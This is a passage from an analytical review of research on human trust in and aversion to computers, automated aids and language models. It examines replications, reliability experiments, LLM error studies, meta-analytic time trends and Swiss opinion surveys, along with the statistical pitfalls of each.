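The averages fit this last explanation well. If people had stopped being polite, we might expect both Dutch groups to average about 4.5, as the Stanford students who gave their ratings on the second computer did. Instead they averaged 5.7, almost exactly the same as the polite group in the original experiment, and the spreads of their ratings were also closer to that group's. This is only weak evidence, because the Dutch students may just have liked the lesson more.

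A third group in the original experiment wrote their ratings on paper, where no computer could read them, and gave less positive ratings than people who answered on the same computer. Heyselaar left this group out because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness. That is a fair objection, but harsher ratings on paper than on either computer would have suggested that participants were being polite to both.

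The effect seems likely to have faded somewhat, though from a starting point well below the 1994 figure. Heyselaar notes that it may have disappeared long before 2022, and lists a 2011 study by Pfeifer and Bickmore among those that found no social response. Yet *The User-In-Context Framework*, from July 2026, still presents the politeness results of the 1990s as established, while noting that they came from single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules. Politeness also differs from trust, since a person can be polite to a computer and still ignore its advice.

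### Keeping the equipment or keeping the novelty

Desktop computers were the same kind of object in 2022 as in 1994, but a computer that commented on its user's work was no longer a novelty. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose between using the same kind of equipment and using something as new to participants as the original was.

A direct replication on old equipment tests whether people still respond to it as earlier participants did. This is an appropriate test of the theory behind the 1994 study, because that theory made no exception for machines that had become familiar. It is also useful to organisations that still run old equipment. For example, an airline with thirty-year-old autopilots needs to know whether today's pilots monitor them as earlier pilots did.

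A conceptual replication on new equipment tests whether the idea applies to the technology people use now, which is what chatbot designers need to know. Heyselaar's result doesn't settle this, because students who feel no need to be polite to a silent desktop may still be polite to a chatbot that jokes with them. Heyselaar counts the earlier successes with newer devices as conceptual replications and expects people to stop responding socially to chatbots too.

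*Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites work by Lazebnik and colleagues in which people grew less polite during an interaction with an AI system, and did so faster than people talking to each other. It also cites a 2023 finding by Lumer and Buschmeier that people are more direct and commanding with AI and save softer wording for humans. But users still judge polite systems more trustworthy. People may therefore stop being polite to machines long before a machine's politeness stops influencing them, and only that influence bears directly on trust.

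*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (April 2026) repeated a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen on company chatbots that write in a "conversational human voice", meaning an informal, personal style. The style still gave users more of a sense of being in contact with someone, which improved their attitude to the brand. However, the effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and how well people knew the brand made no significant difference.

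Seven years of progress in chatbots could explain the smaller effects, since a friendly tone stands out less when most chatbots have one. But repeat studies often find smaller effects even when nothing has changed, because journals prefer striking first results. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to show some participants a chatbot that still seems unusually human. If the informal style's effect has weakened only because the style became ordinary, a more unusual cue should have about as large an effect as the style did in 2019.

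### Machines that improve while people use them

Experimenters can also change the machine during a single session. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge the main colour of an image 300 times with a recommendation from an automated aid. Over the session, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another.

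The group with the worsening aid began with high trust and lost it, as one would expect. But the group with the improving aid also lost trust, and according to Dalhousie University, where the team works, trust kept falling even after the aid had become perfect. Trust did increase in another group, whose aid went from 70% to 100% accuracy, so the aid's starting accuracy seems to matter a great deal.

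The team's explanation is that people who meet a very unreliable aid soon learn to ignore it, and then stop checking whether it has improved. Participants also got no feedback on their answers, so anyone ignoring the aid could not find out that it had improved.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports a similar experiment, but one in which people answered before they saw the aid's recommendation. Each image was 51% blue and 49% orange, or the reverse. With only two options, an aid that is right half the time is no better than guessing. The researchers recruited 139 people online and excluded 59 who did too badly without help, leaving 80.

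This time trust stayed about level in both groups instead of falling, so the most surprising part of the earlier result did not repeat. But when people disagreed with the aid, they switched to its answer slightly more often as it improved (about 2 percentage points more with each block of 50 trials) and slightly less often as it got worse (about 3 points less). Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

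Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that reliance can change without a change in trust. That is probably right, but people may not have noticed the improvement. Someone who is right 75% of the time unaided would be wrong in only a quarter of their disagreements with an aid that answers by coin toss, but in all of their disagreements with a perfect aid. People are presumably less sure of their wrong answers, so they would switch to the better aid's answer more often even if their opinion of the aid never changed.

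Final accuracy rose with the aid's reliability in all of these experiments, but this is even weaker evidence that people adapted. If the same person switched in 40% of disagreements with every aid, their accuracy would still rise from 65% with the coin-toss aid to 85% with the perfect one.

Missing feedback could have explained why trust did not follow reliability, so Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told 80 people the right answer after every trial. Trust still did not follow the aid's reliability. People who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even in the later blocks when it was doing worse than the other group's aid. The gap between the groups may be less certain than reported, because the published test seems to treat each person's repeated ratings as if they came from different people, but the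 feedback clearly did not make trust catch up with reliability.

This suggests that when a company replaces a poor chatbot with a good one, existing users may continue to trust it too little, at least if the company doesn't announce the improvement. Real upgrades usually come with a new name and publicity, which might lead users to reconsider how much they trust the chatbot. On the other hand, participants had to keep using the aid for all 300 trials, while a disappointed customer can leave and never see the better version.

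The design of *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* would suit a test with LLMs. Participants classify ships with an aid that is 90% reliable for one group and 60% for the other, then changes to 75% for both without notice. Any difference in trust between the groups after the change must come from their earlier experience with the aid. A researcher could start one group on an old LLM and another on a newer one, then move both to the same model and tell only half of each group about the change.

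### Errors across successive language models

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and reorganised text such as timetables. The researchers sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and text that did not address the question.

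The larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, were right more often, but they also gave more wrong answers because they hardly ever avoided a question. Early models often produced something that was plainly not an answer, while GPT-4 almost always gave a plausible one. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions and still failed some easy ones, so users could not assume it was reliable on simple tasks.

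In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant. People accepted too many wrong answers on most tasks, except for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. They could tell which questions were hard, but this did not make them reject more answers to those questions.

Zhou and colleagues report these human mistakes by question difficulty, not by model generation, so we can't tell from their results whether people overlook a larger share of GPT-4's errors than of GPT-3's. The results do show that later models gave people a larger number of plausible errors to overlook. Suppose that an early model answers 40 questions in 100 correctly, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, and that a later one answers 65 correctly and gets 35 wrong. If people accept 40% of wrong answers from both, the number of uncaught errors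 rises from 8 to 14, even though the later model is more accurate and its users are no less careful.

That trend may not have continued. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use elaborate reasoning or outside tools, and argue that developers could train models to decline questions more often. If later models more often declined questions they couldn't answer correctly, fewer errors would go uncaught, again without any change in users.

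A model's wording can have a similar effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often people relied on answers that expressed certainty, and found an average of 65% across languages. The probability that someone will rely on a confidently wrong answer is this kind of reliance rate multiplied by how often the model expresses certainty in a wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study, that probability averaged nearly 10%. It could fall by half if a later model used confident wording in half as many wrong answers, even if readers responded to such wording as before.

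Neither study compared how many errors people caught when some did a task with an older model and others did the same task with a newer one. That comparison would come closest to showing whether a new generation changes people's vigilance. It would have to include errors that were equally hard to spot in both models' answers, because a newer model may make subtler mistakes.

### Separating the label from the advice

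When an experimenter replaces a statistical model with a chatbot, both the advice and participants' beliefs about its source change. An experiment can separate the effects of these two changes by giving each combination of source label and advice to a different group. The figures in the example below are invented average weights of advice.

| What participants read about the source | Advice from the statistical model | Advice from the LLM |
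|---|---|---|
| "A statistical model" | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| "An AI chatbot" | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The figure is 0.06 higher for the LLM's advice whatever the label (reading across), perhaps because that advice looks more sensible, and 0.06 lower under the chatbot label whatever the advice (reading down). An ordinary study would compare only the honestly labelled pairs, find 0.40 for both, and conclude that nothing had changed between generations, when in fact two changes had cancelled each other out.

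Existing experiments usually vary only part of this. Antoniou kept the economics answers the same and varied whether participants thought the answers came from economists or chatbots. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues described the support in a simulated medical X-ray task as an AI system, an expert or a novice, and varied its performance from perfect to imperfect and back. This design can show whether people forgive the same failure more easily under one label than another, but it includes only one generation of machine.

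Half of the groups in the full design seem to require researchers to lie about which system gave the answers. Researchers can avoid this by using only questions on which the old and new systems gave the same answer, since either label is then true. But they can then study only the effect of the label, and they must discard the questions on which the newer system is better. An LLM's prose may also reveal its source, whatever the label says. Reducing each answer to a number prevents this, but it also removes the fluency that may be the most important difference between the generations.

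### How many people a comparison needs

Comparing two effects takes many more people than detecting one. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether algorithm appreciation differs by d = 0.3 between statistical models and LLMs. The experiment needs four groups, because for each kind of system, one group gets advice labelled as coming from the machine and another gets the same advice labelled as coming from a person.

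With n people in a group, the sampling variance of each d is about 2/n. The variance of the difference between two independent ds is the sum, 4/n. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change with a 5% risk of a false alarm, which requires the change to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times its standard error. This gives

n = 4 × 2.80² / 0.3² ≈ 350 per group

or 1,400 people in all. Detecting a single d of 0.3 uses 2 in place of 4 in the formula, so it takes about 175 people in each of two groups, or 350 in all. The comparison between generations therefore needs groups twice as large and four times as many people overall. To detect a change of 0.15, each group would need about 1,400.

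Comparisons between published studies fall far short of this. Fu and Hanaki's 37 students relied more on ChatGPT than on a fellow student, by about as much as Logg and colleagues' 202 participants favoured an algorithm when guessing weights. With samples of that size, the comparison could reliably detect only a change in d of about 1.0 or more. The similar figures are encouraging, but algorithm appreciation could have halved or doubled without researchers being able to tell.

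If both systems are available at the same time, a study needs fewer participants if it skips the human advice and compares people who use the old machine with people who use the new one. Detecting a difference of 0.3 then takes only 175 people in each group. This comparison shows which machine people follow more, but not whether they give either one extra weight for being a machine.

### Language models as participants

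Recruiting 1,400 people is expensive, and some researchers have begun to simulate participants with LLMs. For *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) gave versions of two well-known aversion experiments to eight LLMs in mid-2024 and to six newer ones in January 2026. They mainly wanted to learn how LLMs treat other algorithms, but the repeat also shows how stable such simulated answers are.

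In the first experiment, adapted from Castelo and colleagues, each LLM rated its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. All eight 2024 models rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a scale from 1 to 100. They also tended to favour the human most on the same tasks as Castelo's human participants had. At that point, the LLMs seemed to be passable substitutes for human survey respondents.

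The second experiment adapted the forecasting studies of Dietvorst and colleagues. The LLM saw ten past predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the true outcomes. Either the expert or the algorithm had been right 90% of the time, and the other 50%. The LLM then had to bet an imaginary $100 on one of them. Bo and colleagues' published regressions imply roughly the following rates of correct bets on a typical task.

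| Models | Bet correctly when the human was better | Bet correctly when the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 mostly bet on the algorithm even when the human had clearly done better, which is almost the opposite of the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found in people. The LLMs' questionnaire answers matched what people say about algorithms, but their bets did not match what people did after seeing algorithms make mistakes. An experiment that used only the questionnaire would have missed this difference.

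By January 2026, both patterns had changed. In the betting experiment, the newer models nearly always chose the better forecaster, and their remaining preference for algorithms was borderline statistically significant. On the questionnaire, the average gap between ratings of the human and the algorithm had almost disappeared. Only GPT-5 had a significant average gap, which favoured the algorithm. All six models also rated the algorithm above the human more often than expected by chance.

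If the participants had been human, this would look like a striking shift in public opinion in about eighteen months. Bo and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they suggest that the models had become better at reasoning and that their newer training text may contain more favourable views of AI. Only the second explanation would reflect a change in people, and the delay would be unknown. They also warn that newer, more capable models may be worse at simulating people, because people still have the biases that the models have lost.

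Bo and colleagues put each question to a model 100 times. These simulated answers vary because the software picks some of its words at random, not because they come from 100 different people, so a tiny p-value shows mainly that the model is consistent. The models also had no money to lose on the bet and no past experience of being let down by a machine. Wording affected the answers too, as the 2024 models expressed less trust in an "LLM agent" than in an "algorithm", and more in an "expert algorithm".

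LLMs may still be useful for trying out materials, for instance to find an ambiguous instruction before paying people to read it. But an experiment on LLMs can also become impossible to repeat. When Bo and colleagues tested those alternative wordings, the developer of one of their eight original models had already withdrawn it, so they had to use a substitute.

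## Meta-analyses that track results by year

A proper comparison between two generations of machines needs 1,400 people, which few laboratories can recruit. A meta-analysis reaches large numbers more easily by pooling published experiments. If those experiments span twenty years, it can also test whether their results changed over time.

### How a meta-analysis looks for a trend

After converting every result to a d, the analyst averages them, giving more weight to more precise studies. The sampling variance of d is about 0.04 with 50 people in each of two groups and about 0.01 with 200 in each. If every study measured the same underlying effect, the larger study would count four times as much.

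But studies of trust in machines measure quite different effects. Analysts therefore add the variance of the true effects, about 0.25 in one of the pools below, to both figures. The weights become 1/0.26 and 1/0.29, so the larger study counts only about 12% more. The precision of the average then depends mostly on the number of separate studies.

To look for a trend, the analyst fits an equation such as

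d = a + b × year + other features of the study + error

where b is the average change in d from one publication year to the next. Another option is to sort the studies into periods and average each one. This doesn't assume that change follows a straight line, but it leaves fewer studies in each average.

Nobody assigns studies to years at random, so b also reflects changes in the participants, the machines and the questions researchers chose to ask.

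### A drop in aversion from 2020

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, pooled 440 effects from 172 studies that compared responses to AI with responses to a human. The studies came out between 2002 and 2023 and had about 76,000 participants. On average, people slightly favoured the human (d = −0.21). The full results, posted online as *Descriptive Statistics*, split the effects by period and by type of response: cognitive (judgements about the machine), affective (feelings) and behavioural (use of the machine).

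| Published | Number of effects | All responses | Cognitive | Affective | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | 300 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The first three periods show no clear trend, because their averages are too uncertain to tell apart. Then aversion shrank by more than two thirds, from −0.42 to −0.12. If we treat those two estimates as independent, the 95% range for the change is about 0.12 to 0.48. Zehnle and colleagues also report a slope of 0.09 on year. This is presumably the change per standard deviation of publication year, because a slope of 0.09 per calendar year would mean the average rose by almost 2 between 2002 and 2023.

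The drop in aversion came too early for ChatGPT to explain much of it. The newest papers in the pool date from 2023, so researchers must have run most of these experiments before ChatGPT introduced the public to LLMs in late 2022.

The top row of the table deserves little weight because its fourteen effects are split among three types of response, an average of fewer than five each, and several may come from the same article. The apparent drop in feelings about AI, from −0.09 to −0.72, could easily be due to which few studies happened to exist before 2010.

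Comparing the last two rows is safer. Cognitive responses rose by 0.33 and affective ones by 0.43, both more than chance would readily produce. Behavioural responses rose by only 0.13, with a margin of error of about ±0.33. So attitudes to AI became more favourable in these studies, but it isn't clear that behaviour did.

The spread around all these averages is very large. Zehnle and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78. If true effects follow a bell curve with that spread, people favour the machine in about a third of settings, even though the average is negative. With the same spread, they favour it in about 20% of settings when the average is −0.42 and about 40% when it is −0.12. Even in the latest period, then, it would be unsurprising for a new experiment to find either aversion or appreciation.

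### Why 0.02 a year is not a forecast

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effects from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. The average effect size (d) was −0.15. The paper then fitted a model with 22 features of the machine, the task, the users and the study, including the study's publication year. With the other features held constant, d rose by 0.020 with each later year of publication.

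At that rate, an average of −0.15 would reach zero in 0.15 / 0.020 = 7.5 years. The count should start from the typical date of the studies in the pool, some years before 2025, because the average describes those studies. Counting from 2025 would put the end of aversion in late 2032, which is too late.

The slope is also very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.009 and a 95% range from about 0.002 to 0.038 a year. Aversion would disappear in four years at the top of that range and in more than sixty at the bottom.

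The calculation also combines numbers from two different models. The −0.15 is an average over all the studies, while the 0.020 is the yearly rise among studies that are alike in the other 21 features. Those features may change over time. For example, Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.335 lower for AI that carries out decisions itself than for AI that only advises, a difference equal to about 17 years of the yearly rise. If researchers shifted from studying AI that advises to studying AI that acts, average acceptance could fall for years even while acceptance of each kind rose.

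The same model predicts that people accept general-purpose AI more readily than specialised AI, by 0.278. An agent built on a general-purpose LLM has both features, and if their effects add, they almost cancel out. But only 37 of the effect sizes involved general-purpose AI, so this is a rough guess.

A straight line would also continue past zero. At 0.020 a year, d would reach 0.35 after 25 years, a clear preference for machines. There are two reasons not to extend the line that far: the results across Zehnle's periods look more like a sudden change than a steady rise, and public acceptance of AI has fallen in some surveys.

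### When researchers change what they study

People's average preference for AI can rise even if the conditions under which they prefer it stay the same. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies to test their Capability-Personalization Framework. The framework predicts that people prefer AI to a human when they think the AI is more capable and don't think the task calls for attention to the individual case. Otherwise, it predicts that they prefer the human.

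The results fit well, with an average d of 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting.

Suppose these two figures never change, and let p be the share of effects that come from contexts meeting both conditions. Giving every effect equal weight,

average d = 0.27 × p − 0.50 × (1 − p)

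The average is about −0.27 if 30% of the effects come from such contexts and about 0.04 if 70% do. It crosses zero when that share is about 65%. An analyst who compared the two averages would see aversion turn into slight appreciation, although nobody's response to any context had changed.

The lower share is closer to the one found in the literature. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports an analysis, excluding eight outliers, in which 106 of 406 effects (26%) came from contexts that meet both conditions.

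Each extra percentage point of p raises the average by 0.0077. A rise of 0.020 a year, as in Li's model, would need p to grow by 2.6 percentage points a year, which could happen just because researchers got interested in forecasting tasks. Li's model should remove some of this shift, since capability is one of its features. But it codes the AI as more capable than humans in only 21 of 287 effects, so it may miss most of the shift. Zehnle's drop is harder to explain this way, because p would have to grow from about 10% to 49% to move the average from −0.42 to −0.12.

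In Zehnle's data, the average rose within each type of response, though less clearly for behaviour, so a change in what researchers measured can't fully explain the rise. The average also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. People favoured human experts over AI by 0.27 but had no preference between AI and non-experts, which agrees with the individual experiments on aversion. Even if every study had switched from experts to non-experts, the average would have risen by only about 0.27, slightly less than it did. Several smaller changes in the studies could still explain the rise together.

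The share p can also grow because people change their minds. Someone who thought in 2018 that no machine could write a decent letter may now think one can. For that person, letter-writing has moved from the contexts that average −0.50 to those that average 0.27. The pooled result rises as it does when researchers choose different tasks, but in this case the response to a particular task has changed. The rule that links perceived capability to preference has stayed the same.

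To tell these two cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same tasks over many years and ask each year's participants how capable they think the machine is. Qin and colleagues could not do this with old experiments, so they had coders rate each context instead, according to MIT Sloan. The capability rating for a 2003 study therefore came from people who had lived with about two more decades of computing than its participants had. The coders' ratings may also reflect the same general feeling about machines that leads participants to prefer a machine. If so, the framework partly explains that preference by the preference itself.

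The boundary between the two groups of contexts is also rough. When Qin and colleagues moved the cutoffs to the median ratings, the favourable contexts averaged 0.20 and the other three groups ranged from −0.36 to −0.70. The pattern held, but the composition calculation would give somewhat different numbers with these cutoffs.

Qin and colleagues pooled studies from 2000 to 2022 and tested publication year as a moderator. The abstract does not list year among the moderators that made a difference, which include robots, attitudes compared with behaviour, study design and several features of countries. This suggests that year explained little once the contexts were separated, though the abstract may not report every result.

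### Three rounds of research on trust in robots

An older series of meta-analyses covers what makes people trust a machine more. In these studies, a positive d means that a factor raised trust, not that people preferred the machine to a human.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) drew on robot studies from 1996 to 2010 and grouped the factors affecting trust into those concerning the robot, the human and the environment. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to automation of all kinds.

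| Type of evidence | Factor | 2011: robots | 2016: all automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments (standardised difference) | Machine | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Experiments (standardised difference) | Human | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Correlations | Machine | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Correlations | Human | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Hancock and colleagues' 2021 update of the robot analysis, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, kept the three categories and added several factors within them. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, robot factors again mattered more than human ones in the update, but human factors such as satisfaction with the interaction now had a significant effect too.

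The same category ranked first for ten years, while human factors rose from almost no effect to second. This rise doesn't mean that people's personalities or experience began to matter after 2011, because the 2011 experimental estimate for human factors came from two studies with 202 participants, and their results were 0.01 and −0.88. Hancock and colleagues warned at the time that the lack of an effect might reflect a lack of data. The 2016 analysis also included alarms, decision aids and other systems that the 2011 analysis had excluded.

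The three analyses are also not independent, because the 2021 update built on the 2011 one. When an update includes the old studies, a ranking can persist partly because the same evidence is counted twice. A stricter test would rank the factors again using only studies published after 2010.

In the 2011 meta-analysis, the robot characteristic that mattered most was performance, which includes how often the robot fails or gives false alarms. The experimental figure of 0.71 came from only two studies, but later work on AI is consistent with this. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.53 where the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 where they were equal and −0.11 where the AI was better. Capability also had the largest effect in Li's model, at 0.475. The importance of performance is therefore a good candidate for a finding that has lasted, as Lee and See's theory would predict.

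However, Li and colleagues found no effect of reliability, which they defined as consistent performance with little error. Their studies compared AI with a human, while Hancock's measured trust in a robot that participants had watched or used. A low error rate may raise people's trust in a machine without making them prefer it to a human, especially if they think the human is accurate too.

### Where the meta-analyses disagree

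The difference between attitudes and behaviour varies across the analyses. Li's simple averages are similar, at −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, but behavioural results are 0.27 lower in the full model. Appreciation was also stronger in attitudes than in behaviour in Qin's data. Zehnle's averages show the opposite pattern, at −0.14 for behavioural measures and −0.23 for the rest, though chance could explain that gap.

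A fourth analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), found little difference in trust. It included only studies in which the machine and the human partner performed equally well. Trust in the machine was 0.02 lower when researchers measured behaviour and 0.11 lower when they asked people about it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the evidence for no difference was much stronger for behaviour. Participants rated the machines as clearly less competent (−0.46) despite the equal performance, so their opinions again predicted their behaviour poorly.

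Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as "behaviour". Li and colleagues include intentions to use AI as well as actual use. They code 160 of 287 effects as behavioural, but only 7 come from a real-world setting. Zehnle and colleagues list 131 effects as behavioural responses but mark only 67 as having a behavioural outcome measure, so the 131 probably include intentions too. An average of such effects may not apply to someone deciding whether to check a chatbot's answer.

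Imagined encounters can also exaggerate the advantage of humans over machines. When participants in the studies pooled by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues only imagined dealing with a machine, they rated it 0.71 lower than a human on qualities such as rapport and empathy. When they actually dealt with one, they rated it 0.08 higher. If researchers moved from written scenarios to live chatbots, this kind of aversion would therefore disappear from their results, even if people had not changed.

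Zehnle and colleagues say that the effects they measured shrink as studies become more realistic, but the individual comparisons are less convincing. Aversion was slightly weaker when participants' rewards depended on their choices (−0.16 versus −0.22) but slightly stronger in field settings (−0.25 versus −0.21), and neither difference was significant.

The results for human-like design conflict more directly. In Li's model, acceptance is 0.376 lower for AI with a human appearance or human-like language. Zehnle's averages are −0.07 for human-like AI and −0.23 for the rest, a small difference in the opposite direction. Both results rest on few human-like cases, 18 in Li's pool and 49 in Zehnle's. Li's effect was also much smaller, and not significant, before the model controlled for other features.

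Results for robots also conflict. Zehnle's average for AI that the study called a robot was −0.83, by far the worst of any label, but it drew on only 13 effects. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms. Both results might be true, because Qin's finding concerns contexts in which people already favour AI. For example, people may welcome a robot that lifts boxes but dislike one that offers care. In *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026) found stronger aversion to highly human-like or embodied AI. Aversion was weaker or even reversed in standardised hotels and in embarrassing situations, where guests may be glad that a machine doesn't judge them.

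If analyses of the same period disagree on whether a design feature's effect is positive or negative, that feature is a poor choice for tracking change over time. For example, a 2026 study of human-like chatbots that contradicted Li's result would agree with the direction of Zehnle's, so its date would not explain the contradiction.

The analyses presumably include many of the same papers, so their agreement does not count as several independent confirmations. Qin's analysis includes the experiments by Dietvorst, Logg, Castelo and Longoni and their colleagues, as well as Promberger and Baron's medical study. The other analyses searched much the same literature.

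### Changing tastes and late publication

Publication bias can create a trend if it changes over time, though researchers usually treat it as constant. Suppose that, every year, half of all experiments find aversion (d = −0.4) and half find appreciation (d = 0.2). The true average is −0.10. If journals publish every experiment that finds aversion but only a third of those that find appreciation, the published average is −0.25. If they later publish both kinds equally, it rises to −0.10, and a meta-analysis would show aversion falling by more than half.

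Something like this could have happened. The 2015 paper made aversion a popular subject, and the 2019 paper gave journal editors a reason to be interested in the opposite result.

The usual checks for bias are mostly reassuring. Li and colleagues ran four and found little sign of bias, even though they included only work from well-ranked outlets. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues also found minimal risk. Qin's results are more mixed. According to the supplement, published effects were 0.83 lower than unpublished ones in contexts where the AI seemed less capable and personal attention seemed necessary. They were 0.82 higher where the AI seemed more capable and personal attention also seemed necessary.

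These checks examine all the studies together, so they could miss two biases that ran in opposite directions at different times and partly cancelled out. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) describes a method that would help and applies it to studies of how minimum wages affect employment. The method lets the chance of publishing each kind of result vary by year and estimates whether that chance has changed. Applied to research on algorithm aversion, it could show whether journals' preferences changed along with the average published result.

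That analysis also dates each study by when it first circulated, which matters because publication can come years after an experiment. Logg and colleagues' forecasting question about Britain and the European Union had a deadline of July 2017, but their paper came out in 2019. If delays range from one to four years, a sudden change in November 2022 would look gradual in papers published from late 2023 to 2026.

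The delay affects meta-analyses as well as individual papers. The studies in Qin's meta-analysis end in 2022, those in Zehnle's in 2023 and those in Zhou's in 2024. All three analyses were published in 2025, but most of their evidence concerns machines from before ChatGPT.

### Meta-analyses that stay open

Researchers can keep a meta-analysis current by adding new studies after publication, which is called living meta-analysis. Li and colleagues built a web tool that lets other researchers enter new effect sizes, rerun the analysis and look at particular groups of studies. Zehnle and colleagues put their data and code online with a form for submitting new results.

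Adding new studies to a single average would hide recent change. Suppose researchers added 100 chatbot experiments with an average d of 0.20 to Zehnle's 440 effects. With equal weights, the overall average would move only from −0.21 to about −0.13. It would still indicate aversion, although the new experiments on average found the opposite. An open analysis needs to show recent studies separately, or at least each generation of machine.

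Frequent updates also bring more false alarms. If there is no true trend and analysts run one test at the usual 5% level, they have a 5% chance of reporting a trend. If they test five times as equal batches of data accumulate, the chance of at least one significant result rises to about 14%. Statisticians who monitor medical trials set stricter thresholds for this reason, and a living meta-analysis could do the same.

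Voluntary submissions may be biased too, because researchers with striking results have more reason to submit them. Regular searches by the analysis's maintainers would reduce this bias. The entries would be more useful for tracking whether findings last if each recorded the month of data collection and the exact model participants used, as well as the year of publication.

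## Surveys repeated over time and the questionnaires they use

Meta-analysts combine experiments that differ in task, machine and measure. Pollsters avoid much of this problem when they ask similar people the same question year after year. In the pooled experiments, aversion to AI decreased from 2020 onward, but attitudes worsened in two repeated surveys from the years around and after ChatGPT's release.

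### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of Swiss adults conducted before and after ChatGPT's launch. A polling company questioned 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. It set quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted the answers to match the population on those traits as well as education and political orientation.

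Both groups considered the same seven decisions: spotting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each, they rated how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system".

| Answer, averaged over the seven decisions | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
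| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Don't know | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Outright rejection rose by six percentage points. The share who objected at all, strongly or mildly, rose slightly less, from 47% to 52%. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer fell from 2.77 to 2.60, or about 0.13 standard deviations. That is a real change in a year and a half, but small compared with most effects in the experiments on aversion.

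Respondents also chose the best way to make each decision. Support for leaving it to a human alone rose from 18% to 26%, and support for leaving it to AI alone fell from 8% to 7%. Two thirds still wanted a combination of human and AI in 2023, down from 72%. So most people who dislike the idea of AI making decisions may still be willing to take its advice, which is what chatbot users mostly do.

Baumann and colleagues report a statistically significant fall in acceptance for four of the seven decisions in a figure caption, but for five in the text. The demand for human control rose significantly for five decisions, which may explain the discrepancy.

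The two groups seem to have been different people. Baumann and colleagues don't mention following anyone from one round to the next, they collected answers anonymously, and they compared the years with a test for separate samples. The results therefore show how far the average moved but not which people changed their minds.

They also report that gaps between social groups widened, but the evidence for this is uneven. On medical diagnosis, women rated AI 0.37 points lower than men did in 2022 and 0.51 points lower in 2023. The standard errors are 0.12 and 0.09, so the 0.14-point increase has a margin of error of about ±0.29 and could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a widening gap between language regions is more convincing. The share who wanted only a human to decide about ending a therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers and from 28% to 32% among German speakers.

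With only two points in time, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused the decline, because acceptance may already have been falling before 2022. Swiss news coverage of AI also tripled over the period, and Baumann and colleagues suspect that stories about invented facts and biased systems caused much of the decline. If so, people were reacting to what they had read, and their answers are weak evidence of how they would treat a system they had used themselves.

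### What people picture when they read "AI"

Baumann and colleagues tried to keep the meaning of "AI" fixed. Before the questions, respondents read that it meant software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions, not film villains such as Skynet. The examples included Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, self-driving cars and facial recognition, but no chatbot like ChatGPT.

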